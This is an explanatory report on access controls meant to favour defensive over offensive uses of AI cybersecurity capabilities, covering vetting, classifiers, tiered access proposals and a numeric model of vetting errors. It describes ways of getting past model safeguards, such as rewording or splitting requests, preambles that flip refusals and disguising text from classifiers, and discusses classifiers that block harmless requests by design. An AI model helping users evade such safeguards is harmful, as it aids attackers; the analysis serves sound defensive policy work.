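# Access controls that favour defensive over offensive uses of AI

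## Dual-use AI and the controls available to developers

Asymmetric access controls are the rules and mechanisms an AI developer uses to try to make a capability easier to use for defence than for attack. The developer might check who a user is, tie what the model will do to the user's job and purpose, and monitor what the user does with it. Most of the work so far concerns cybersecurity, because AI models have become good at finding faults in software and writing code that exploits them. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both the owners of those systems and people who plan to break into them want that work done.

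In December 2025 the maintainers of React, a toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw in its server components. Someone who runs a React website might ask an AI model for a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates a working attack, to check that a repair has worked. An intruder looking for unrepaired websites could make the same request and find the program just as useful. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) printed responses to this request. The ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 declined and offered substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions, but the same model wrote the attack program for an account that OpenAI had vetted. When a further prompt asked for a test against a live website, the model refused the vetted account. A more permissive model, reserved for a smaller group of customers, built the attack workflow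 and tried it on a test service.

An AI capability is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either, depending on who asks and why.

### The vocabulary of attack and repair

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weak procedures and controls as well as code. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. In the React case, the flaw was the vulnerability and the demonstration program was an exploit for it. A zero-day vulnerability is one still unknown to the people who could repair it, and NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers attacks through such a flaw.

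A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem, and it gives no protection until someone installs it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes patching in a large organisation as identifying the patch, ranking it against others, acquiring it, installing it and verifying the installation.

Defenders also carry out attacks, with permission. In a penetration test, specialists try to get past a system's security features to find its weaknesses. They often launch real attacks on real systems, using what NIST's *penetration testing* entry calls "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". A red team, according to NIST's *red team* entry, is a group that an organisation authorises to imitate an adversary, so that the defending staff can see what an attack would achieve and what stops it. A tester and an intruder may run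 identical code, and nothing in the code shows that the tester has the system owner's authorisation.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

The text of a request carries some information, mostly about the stakes. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) grade how much a request would contribute to an attack as the user adds to it. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for the security flaws on a standard industry list contributes a little. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit for any flaws found. If the user then asks the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the request covers nearly the whole attack. A developer can set a limit somewhere on this scale, but a security scan alone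 is both routine defensive testing and a sensible first step in a breach.

The intent behind a request is much harder to judge than its stakes. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two prompts asking for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords or keys, download them, and delete the access logs. The prompts differed only in their preamble, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. Anyone who learns which preamble works can write it, and the researchers conclude that a request alone is not enough to judge its author's intent reliably. They therefore told their expert raters to ignore stated purpose and rate the technical substance. The experts still disagreed on some points, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database.

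Users can get round a content check by rewording a request or by splitting the task into separate requests. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from Irregular, the security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, gives the example of a port scanner, a tool that looks for open doors on a network. It consists of a counting script and some code that connects to a given port, and a user can ask for each separately. The same problem arises in biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but it could also be one part of a larger question, how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, which a safety system would refuse if someone asked it directly. Wybitul argues that models and filters infer the user's situation from material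 the user supplied, which an adversary can make up. Information that is hard to fake has to come from outside the conversation.

### Where a developer can act

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from reaching it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A developer can intervene at about seven points, which differ mainly in what the developer knows at each.

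The earliest control is the choice of which model to release and to whom. At this stage the developer has test results on the model's capabilities but knows nothing about individual users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a split release, with the model broadly available but its most advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a small group of testers. Wybitul considers a stricter version, in which users with different credentials get different models. This would resist manipulation well, since users cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks, but a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives up most of the later controls.

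Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model has only the request and the conversation so far to go on, so refusal is most dependable when the request is plainly harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives credential theft as an example. The company concedes that the purpose of a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be responsible repair or a break-in. The word "my" does not help much, because the model cannot check whose code it is.

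Classifiers are separate models or detectors that label requests, answers or internal activity as allowed or suspect. Most read text. OpenAI has added some that read activations, the numbers inside the model as it works, and has extended its safeguards to take in context from more than one conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four kinds of use:

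- prohibited use, such as building ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as exploit development and penetration testing
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging and log analysis

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company set this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic, good and bad uses in the high-risk group differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. A text classifier has neither piece of information, so the company planned to block that group until it could better restrict access to people it knew to be legitimate. Anthropic also tries to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, so whether a search should be blocked can change when a competitor releases a model.

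Developers have options other than flat refusal when a request is labelled suspicious. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) mentions blocking the output, sending the prompt to a less capable model, or escalating the case for enforcement. Irregular's list of options also includes answering while monitoring the user, and answering once the user has passed a check, which could range from providing a phone number to completing the full "know your customer" procedure that banks must follow.

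Identity checks use evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a government photo ID from individuals. Organisations must also provide a legal name, address and registration number. Firms that want help with offensive testing must show evidence that they do this work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. An attacker cannot produce this evidence by rewording a prompt, but might get around the checks with a stolen account or a front company. Proof of identity also does not show who owns the server that a user is about to test.

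Role-based permissions partly close that gap by using information from the customer. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans and in its developer console, an administrator must assign approved access to particular roles or workspaces before anyone can use it. On its Team plans, approval gives every user access. By default, approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and work for clients needs a separate application. Before it widens access, OpenAI wants more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Neither company's paperwork confirms the target and authorisation for every individual request.

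Usage monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts, so it may catch a user who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. It can take into account a user's history and the timing of a request. Irregular contrasts a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques with a long-standing user who has a record of defensive research. It also suggests that a model might refuse to write exploits for a flaw published this week but agree to write them for an old one that most systems should have patched. This monitoring depends on records. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it keep prompts and outputs for a time (data retention), but exempts some organisations.

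The last control is to suspend the account. By then the developer can draw on everything it has collected, and OpenAI describes a mix of automated and human review that weighs severity and repeat behaviour. Short of suspension, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow a customer's access as well as withdraw it. Suspension prevents further requests but does not take back an exploit that the model has already written.

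### Measures of success and kinds of evidence

Whether such controls favour defenders depends on four quantities:

1. Attackers admitted: people with harmful purposes who obtain the capability anyway, whether by deceiving the vetting process, stealing an account or getting round the filters.
2. Defenders turned away: people with legitimate work who meet a refusal, fail the vetting or never apply.
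3. Harm done before detection: the damage an admitted attacker causes before the developer notices and intervenes.
4. Flaws repaired before attackers have equal tools: what defenders achieve with their head start, the time between their access to a capability and attackers' access to an equal one.

The first two conflict. Irregular holds that any policy will make both kinds of error, and OpenAI says that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely hurting defensive work. Headcounts can also mislead. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the harm, so one hostile intelligence service might matter more than a thousand amateurs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists attackers ranging from states to thrill seekers with downloaded tools, and defenders ranging from national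 governments to small firms that cannot afford a large security team. A programme's effect depends on which of them it lets in. Timing matters too. CTech, a technology news site, reports that legitimate analysis was blocked when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on itself, and lists this among the problems that surfaced.

The fourth quantity counts repairs because finding a flaw without fixing it can make things worse. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, since attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it, while the patch may be days, weeks or months away. Once a patch is available, an organisation may still have to test it or wait for a scheduled outage before installing it. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from the patch itself. NCSC New Zealand, the country's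 national cyber security centre, warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The value of a head start therefore depends largely on the repairs that people finish during it.

No single kind of evidence covers all four quantities. Theory can identify the conditions under which a control would help, but seldom how much; Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. Experiments can measure one safeguard in isolation, but the conditions may not match real use. OpenAI gives that warning about some of its own Astra results, and AISI, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, treats drawing a usable conclusion from a test result as a key challenge. Programme records can provide counts of vetted users and repaired flaws, but developers mostly compile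 these records about their own programmes, and the records cannot show what the same defenders would have achieved without the programme. An incident report can prove that a route to misuse exists, but it is weak evidence of how common the route is, because undetected cases are never recorded. Older vetting systems, such as those in banking, offer years of experience with false identities and excluded customers, though bank transfers and requests for code differ in speed and in how easily they can be traced or reversed. User accounts show how people experience the friction that controls create. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in Anthropic's programming tool and then approved a few days after applying to the verification programme. This is good evidence that such blocks and approvals happen, but it doesn't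 show how often.

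## Proposals to grant access by risk, identity and purpose

### From withholding models to controlling their use

The idea of vetting users grew out of an older argument about whether developers should publish their models at all. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news. The smaller versions were also worse at every other kind of writing. Researchers at Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model.

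*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) drew on both cases to argue that holding back part of a model is a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones. A developer also cannot take back what it has published, and recipients can pass it on. Shevlane proposed structured access instead, in which the developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and people use it remotely. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A second set of controls stops users from copying or altering the model to escape the use controls. Some controls are bureaucratic. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could reject applicants who plan to use it that way, without removing medical texts from the training data.

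Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered only through its own interface. OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and reviewed the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

A second proposal adapted know-your-customer rules from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers. The checks would begin above a threshold of total computing operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it already bills. Providers would keep records and report customers who matched official profiles of high-risk entities. Egan and Heim favoured applying controls through the cloud because a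 provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. But their scheme targeted people who train powerful new models and excluded the computing power that runs finished ones, so it would not have covered someone asking an existing model for an exploit.

Both proposals are history now, though later ones still rely on Shevlane's hosted model and on the bank-style customer check.

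### Differential access

Structured access gives a developer the means to choose its users, but no rule for choosing them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed one for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). IAPS complained that developers usually decide on release by considering how people could misuse a capability, without asking which defenders could safely use it. Differential access means shaping who can use a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS describes three approaches:

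- Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, perhaps publishing its weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through early access, discounts or technical help.
- Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer sorts users into tiers, checks identities and controls which functions each tier can reach.
- Deny by Default suits the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a few closely vetted and monitored defenders get in.

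The first step is to assess the model's capability, for which IAPS recommends a scale from AISI. The scale runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, while customers can raise it cheaply by adding tools or further training. IAPS uses the level as a proxy for risk because measuring risk directly would require detailed models of who would attack whom, and how. It sets no fixed scores for the boundaries between the approaches, which it treats as a matter of judgement.

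IAPS also assesses defenders on two scales, maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use an AI tool. Criticality is how much other people depend on it. Organisations that score high on both, such as Microsoft or the security firm CrowdStrike, are "keystone defenders" and would get access first. Many power and water companies are critical but immature, so IAPS would often reach them through the firms that supply their security products. Independent researchers and academics are usually mature but not critical. They can find flaws in widely used software, but they are numerous and hard to oversee, and IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access if model capability or misuse rises sharply.

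In a sample set of tiers for Manage Access, keystone defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards and can use it to automate plainly malicious operations. Smaller security vendors, start-ups and researchers can have the model write a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use work. OpenAI's models made a similar distinction in the React case, where they gave the vetted account a demonstration exploit but refused its request for a test on a live website.

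Even under Deny by Default, which lets a developer refuse everyone, IAPS encourages developers to find ways to give defenders an advantage. It argues that refusing access does not stop the attackers who matter most, because they can use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model or, if they are states, build their own. Refusing everyone therefore risks what IAPS calls an "offensive overhang", in which defenders have never worked with the kind of tool their opponents are using.

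One of IAPS's four example schemes is for a model so capable that its owner lets almost nobody else use it. The owner runs the model and sells or gives away the results. The owner might test a keystone defender by staging the kind of attack a leading intelligence service would mount, or notify a software company of flaws the model has found. Staged attacks can take scarce, skilled people weeks or months, so automating them could help far more organisations. The defender has no access to the model, so an intruder who steals the defender's passwords does not gain access either.

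One practical difficulty is that the owner would need access to the defender's sensitive systems. Defenders might also fear that a government running the service would keep the flaws for its own attacks, while a company-run service might be too expensive for the organisations that need it most. When IAPS described the scheme, nobody had tried it or most of the rest of the framework, which IAPS presents as a starting point.

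### A credential for each kind of knowledge

Whereas IAPS classifies organisations, Wybitul classifies knowledge and asks what a person should have to prove before a model provides a particular piece of it. The developer carries out the first two of the framework's four steps in advance, and the other two happen each time the model answers.

First, experts divide a field into content categories and rate the risk of each. Existing rulebooks help but are usually too coarse. Biosafety levels, for instance, rate whole organisms. The experts would have to break "growing a dangerous pathogen" into how to obtain, culture and purify it and how to run the equipment, then judge how often each part is used for harmless work and how often for harmful work.

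Second, the developer attaches a verification requirement to each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone. Users must pass an identity check to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. Commercial services provide these checks for less than two dollars a user. Detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification, which is meant to show that the holder can handle such material responsibly.

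Third, the system classifies what the model is writing. Wybitul's question about antibodies and viral surface proteins sounds like homework, but the system classifies the answer as high-risk, so it checks whether the user has the certification.

The fourth step is the response. A user with the certification gets the answer. If the user lacks it and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model write the answer, but log the exchange and review it before release. Wybitul also mentions tighter restrictions for people who repeatedly hit the limits.

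Because the system refuses by default, an attacker gains much less by splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. Each sensitive part requires a credential, however it is worded.

Wybitul considers the scheme's drawbacks in two cases. In the first, the developer requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. The scheme remains safe as long as very few adversaries pass the check. In the second, the developer also tries to stop people from assembling harmful answers out of permitted parts. This burdens users more, because they need verification for knowledge that is now available without it.

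To estimate how much friction a badly calibrated system would add, Wybitul imagines one that demands verification for every question about pathogens. The estimate uses a public dataset of one million anonymised conversations with Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul kept topics whose labels contained word fragments such as "virus", "microb", "immune" and "infect", dropped those containing fragments such as "agric" or "nutri", and found that the rest made up 0.85% of the total. A similar method gave 2.98% for all of biology. Wybitul compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that one of Anthropic's filtering systems wrongly refused, and concludes that developers would probably accept the added friction.

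The figure gives only a rough sense of scale. The fragments "neuro" and "cell" capture a good deal of material unrelated to pathogens, so the true share may be lower. It could also be higher, because the data came only from the free and Pro versions of Claude's chat service, and professional biologists may well work through business accounts or their own software. An average over all users also obscures how unevenly the check would affect them. Most people would never encounter it, but a virologist would encounter it immediately and need to pass it to get access. Wybitul gives no equivalent figure for cybersecurity, where the share of affected requests could be quite different.

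### Three ways to build the check

Somewhere in the system, something has to notice that an answer belongs to a restricted category. Wybitul compares three designs.

Giving users with different credentials separate models would be the most robust design but the least practical, because a developer would have to maintain so many models. Anthropic says filtering training data has the same problem, because a developer that wanted one version for a vetted biosecurity lab and another without advanced virology would have to train both, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

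External classifiers are at the other extreme. Developers already use them and can update them without retraining the model. But classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and an attacker can disguise an exchange in a form that the model can decode but the classifier can't.

Wybitul's own idea lies between the two. It uses one model with a small expert module for each restricted category. The developer would first remove the restricted knowledge from an existing model, then train a new model to imitate the stripped one. During this training, a technique called gradient routing would ensure that virology texts, for example, changed only the virology module. When a question needed virology, the module would switch on, and a mechanism outside the model would detect this and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off would avoid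 the check but also lose access to the virology knowledge.

This argument works only if the restricted knowledge stays in its module. Wybitul had not tested whether it does, and calls the method entirely theoretical.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related design in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, training single models with a shared core and removable modules. They found evidence that one such model can approximate several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data filtered out. AE Studio, the company where most of the team works, reports that this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and calls the research preliminary. The result supports Wybitul's central assumption, though the models tested were much smaller than leading models.

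In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the developer activates the modules that a given access profile allows and disables the rest before the model answers. In Wybitul's scheme, the model decides when to call on a module, and that choice triggers the credential check. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes another system that hides its private modules before the model chooses which parts of itself to use, and cites recent attacks on that choice as a reason not to rely on it for security. The check's reliance on the model's choice therefore now looks like the part of Wybitul's scheme to change.

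### Reviewing the purpose as well as the person

A biosafety certificate shows what someone is qualified to do, but not what they are currently doing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), shortly before IAPS and Wybitul published. They proposed that the developer begin with a policy on which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use for review, much as scientists at many institutions submit protocols for dual-use experiments.

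The developer would vet the applicant separately. It might ask for government identification, check terrorist lists and press coverage, and look through the person's past queries for signs of misuse. It would then keep checking whether the person's queries matched the stated purpose. Shah and colleagues suggest watching for the warning signs that banks use, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change of account owner. They also suggest penalising attempts to evade monitoring, including letting an unauthorised person use the account.

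Shah and colleagues describe two ways to connect the review to the model. One gives approved users separate, secured access to a model with the dangerous capability, while everyone else gets a model without it. The other gives everyone the same model and checks permission only when someone tries to use the restricted capability. This lets more people use the full model for ordinary work, but the developer has to recognise every attempt, which brings back the classifier problem. The paper presents these as options in a young field and reports no trial of the review process.

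Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would move much of the decision about access from developers to independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. These bodies would assign every AI system to one of three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, where registration and monitoring requirements tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, for vetted purposes, and their weights stay private. To justify the ban on publishing weights, Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from open models, in one case for less than $200 of computing time.

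Four indicators determine the tier: the system's capability, how autonomously it acts, how serious the consequences are in the field where it works, and its declared use and safety record. The highest wins:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so a developer gains nothing by describing a dangerous model as a teaching aid. If a company offers a model for schools, that purpose alone would suggest Tier 1, but the model goes into Tier 3 if tests show that it can carry out serious cyberattacks.

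Toh and Jain also state the principle as a function in which permitted access narrows as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and widens with demonstrated safety. They attach no numbers to it, so a regulator can use it to judge which way access should move but not where to put a boundary.

The bigger problem here is that MAIAM classifies whole systems, so a general-purpose model with one dangerous ability would belong in Tier 3 for every use, including translation. OpenAI's split release of Astra, which made the model widely available but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity work, doesn't fit this scheme easily. MAIAM would keep powerful models from the general public, but within Tier 3 it offers little beyond "legitimate need" and organisational responsibility for distinguishing defenders from attackers.

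### What counts as proof of good purpose

None of these proposals can observe a purpose, so each accepts something else in its place.

Egan and Heim judge customers' intent by verifying their identity, checking whether they match a high-risk profile and looking at how much computing power they buy. IAPS relies on an organisation's record: no malicious history, working security controls, audits, good references and, at higher levels of access, a description of the planned use. Much of this is evidence of competence rather than intent, and an organisation's criticality is not evidence of intent at all. IAPS would give Microsoft access because the benefit would be large and the risk of losing control small. That is a sensible reason to choose Microsoft, but it is not evidence of what an individual employee intends to do with the access.

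Wybitul accepts a professional credential, which is harder to fake than a story in a prompt and links the request to a named person. But everyone who holds the credential gets the same treatment, whatever they are working on. MAIAM uses the purpose the developer declares mainly to classify the product.

Only Shah and colleagues propose asking users to commit to a purpose and then comparing that purpose with their behaviour. This seems the strongest of the tests, because a liar has to keep the lie consistent over weeks of use. It is also the most laborious and intrusive. It would struggle with the most important case in cybersecurity, in which a person says "penetration testing" and then asks for exploits. That behaviour matches the stated purpose whether or not the target's owner has agreed. A developer could ask for the owner's written authorisation, but none of these designs routinely requires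 it.

### Missing credentials and knowledge that will not divide

Requiring certificates could exclude qualified researchers because, as Wybitul acknowledges, some certifications do not exist in every country. Wybitul says developers should work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. Manual approval would help individuals, but staff would again have to judge strangers' documents from unfamiliar systems, which the certificates were supposed to avoid. IAPS, by contrast, intends some exclusion by country, and its criteria for assessing defenders include an organisation's location and its ties to hostile states.

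Poor organisations face a similar barrier. IAPS accepts that access tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and names water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as frequent targets with little money for security. It proposes favouring suppliers whose work protects many customers at once. This is plausible for a flaw in a widely used product, which one supplier can repair for everybody, but it helps less when a hospital has set up its own network badly or never installs the repair. IAPS found that misconfiguration was the main or larger problem in all five attacks on infrastructure that it examined. In a 2026 Lawfare article, IAPS writers said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete strategy for turning model access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

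The deepest objection is that some knowledge may not divide into safe and dangerous parts. Wybitul concedes that every component of a harmful project might also be essential to harmless work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against this objection, since it controls precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons. Where the division works badly, Wybitul would let developers adjust the strictness of checks in each field after a partial rollout has revealed the drawbacks. In some fields, they might leave things as they are.

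Cybersecurity is a harder case than chemistry. Finer categories cannot separate a tester's exploit from an intruder's, so access must depend entirely on the user's credential. IAPS suggests giving defenders a narrower model that handles only software and security. Someone who stole access to it would get no help with biological weapons, but IAPS acknowledges that they could still use it for cyberattacks.

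## When vetting helps defenders more than attackers

If only a credential separates a tester's exploit from an intruder's, whether vetting helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on how often the credential check is wrong. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these errors add up.

Suppose 99,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers apply to use a strong cybersecurity model. Vetting that passes 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers would admit 89,100 defenders and 100 attackers, and turn away 9,900 defenders. The share of attackers would fall from one in 100 applicants to about one in 890 admitted users.

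Now add a monitor that flags 95% of attackers and 1% of defenders. It flags 95 of the 100 attackers along with 891 defenders, which makes 986 flags in all. Only about one flag in ten points to an attacker, although the monitor makes few mistakes about either group. The calculation is easier to follow as odds:

attackers ÷ defenders among the flags = (1 ÷ 99) × (10% ÷ 90%) × (95% ÷ 1%) = 95 ÷ 891

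A flag multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 95, but vetting has already lowered those odds to 1:891.

A developer that suspended every flagged account would cut off about nine defenders for each attacker. Reviewing 986 cases by hand is feasible, but the workload depends on what period the 1% covers. If the monitor wrongly flags a random 1% of defenders each week, it will flag about 41% of them at least once in a year.

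### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Attackers admitted | Attackers the monitor misses | Defenders turned away | Share of flags that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.1% of applicants are malicious | 10 | 0.5 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Vetting passes 1% of attackers | 10 | 0.5 | 9,900 | 1% |
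| Vetting passes 99% of defenders | 100 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| Monitor flags 99% of attackers | 100 | 1 | 9,900 | 10% |
| Monitor flags 0.1% of defenders | 100 | 5 | 9,900 | 52% |

Reducing false alarms makes each flag much more likely to be correct but doesn't catch any more attackers. Stricter vetting cuts the number of attackers tenfold, but reviewers must then check 900 flags to find nine or ten attackers.

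These head counts all leave out how much damage each attacker can do. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 malicious applicants are amateurs who would each do one unit of harm, and the last is a skilled group that would do 10,000. If vetting passes everyone at the same 10% rate, the expected harm before any monitoring is about 1,100 units. If the skilled group has a convincing front company and gets through 90% of the time, the expected harm rises to about 9,100 units, although the expected number of attackers admitted rises only from 100 to just under 101. Rejecting every amateur would then remove only about 1% of the harm.

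The most important assumption is how often the most dangerous attackers pass vetting, which an average pass rate can hide. This is also the hardest rate to measure, because such attackers are few and try not to be noticed.

Stolen accounts make this worse. A thief who takes over a defender's account never applies, so stricter vetting does not prevent the theft. Each defender the programme admits also adds an account that could be stolen. If thieves take over one in 1,000 of the admitted defenders' accounts, that adds 89 attackers to the original 100.

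The monitor's speed can matter more than its catch rate. If it catches 95 of 100 attackers after each has done half the intended damage, the total harm equals that of 52.5 unmonitored attackers. Raising the catch rate to 99% only reduces that to 50.5, while catching the same 95 after a tenth of the damage reduces it to 14.5. This assumes that all attackers are equally harmful and equally easy to catch, which overstates the monitor's benefit.

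### What a credential has to cost an attacker

The pass rates in the model are fixed, but real attackers decide whether access is worth the effort. Economists study this kind of problem as signalling and screening. Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets used education as its example. An employer can infer ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get. If everyone could get the degree with the same small effort, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

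For access to an AI model, let *v* be what access is worth to someone and *c* what it costs them to pass the check. The check separates the two groups if

*c*(defender) < *v*(defender) and *c*(attacker) > *v*(attacker)

Making access expensive does not by itself favour defenders. If access is worth $50,000 a year to a small testing firm and $500,000 to a ransomware gang, a $100,000 fee keeps out the firm but not the gang. Requiring a public record of finding and reporting security flaws works better. The firm already has one and only has to fill in a form, while the gang would have to do years of honest work or find another way in. An attacker will use the easiest route available, whether that is earning the credential, forging it, bribing someone who has it or stealing an account. A demanding interview therefore does little to stop attackers if they can buy a working account for a few hundred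 dollars.

How well vetting works depends on the attacker. A photo ID check probably deters many of the thrill seekers on Lohn's list of attackers, because they would have to give up their anonymity for something they want only mildly. The same is probably true of ordinary criminals who work alone and within reach of the police, since applying exposes them to possible prosecution. But Lohn notes that cybercriminals often work from countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and that some groups are large and skilled. The threat of prosecution is weak for these groups, and they can treat a front company as an ordinary business expense.

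Screening almost entirely fails to stop insiders. A disgruntled employee of a vetted firm has already passed the check honestly, so misusing the AI takes almost no extra effort. Lohn adds that insiders can do serious damage with little technical skill because of what they can already reach, and that hostile states sometimes recruit them. At that point, only the firm's own controls or the developer's monitoring can help.

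States can meet almost any vetting requirement that a developer could reasonably impose on defenders. A state can issue a genuine passport in a false name, or run a security company that does real work for real clients. But a state that already has strong tools of its own may gain less from access.

Open-weight models make access to a vetted model less valuable to attackers, because it helps them only as far as that model outperforms the best one they can get without vetting. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 to run on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same run cost about $85 on the older Claude models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched. An attacker who can download a model nearly as good as the vetted one has little reason to fake an identity to get access. Screening therefore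 becomes easier as open models catch up, but it also provides less protection.

### How long the head start lasts

The head-start argument is that attackers will eventually get an equal tool, but defenders who have the tool first can find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed before then.

The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated exploits on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations under Project Glasswing. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, and that Glasswing's members had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws. Even Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments through a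 tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In October 2026, Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate uses an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

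*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that open-weight models were only about three months behind in general capability. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability. A publicly available Claude model had reached that level 93 days earlier.

Part of the difference comes from when each gap was measured, because a gap counted this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days accumulated afterwards. GLM-5.3 was about two months old when Epoch published, so its gap at release was probably four to five months. The two estimates also used different open models, since Kimi's weights weren't yet available in October.

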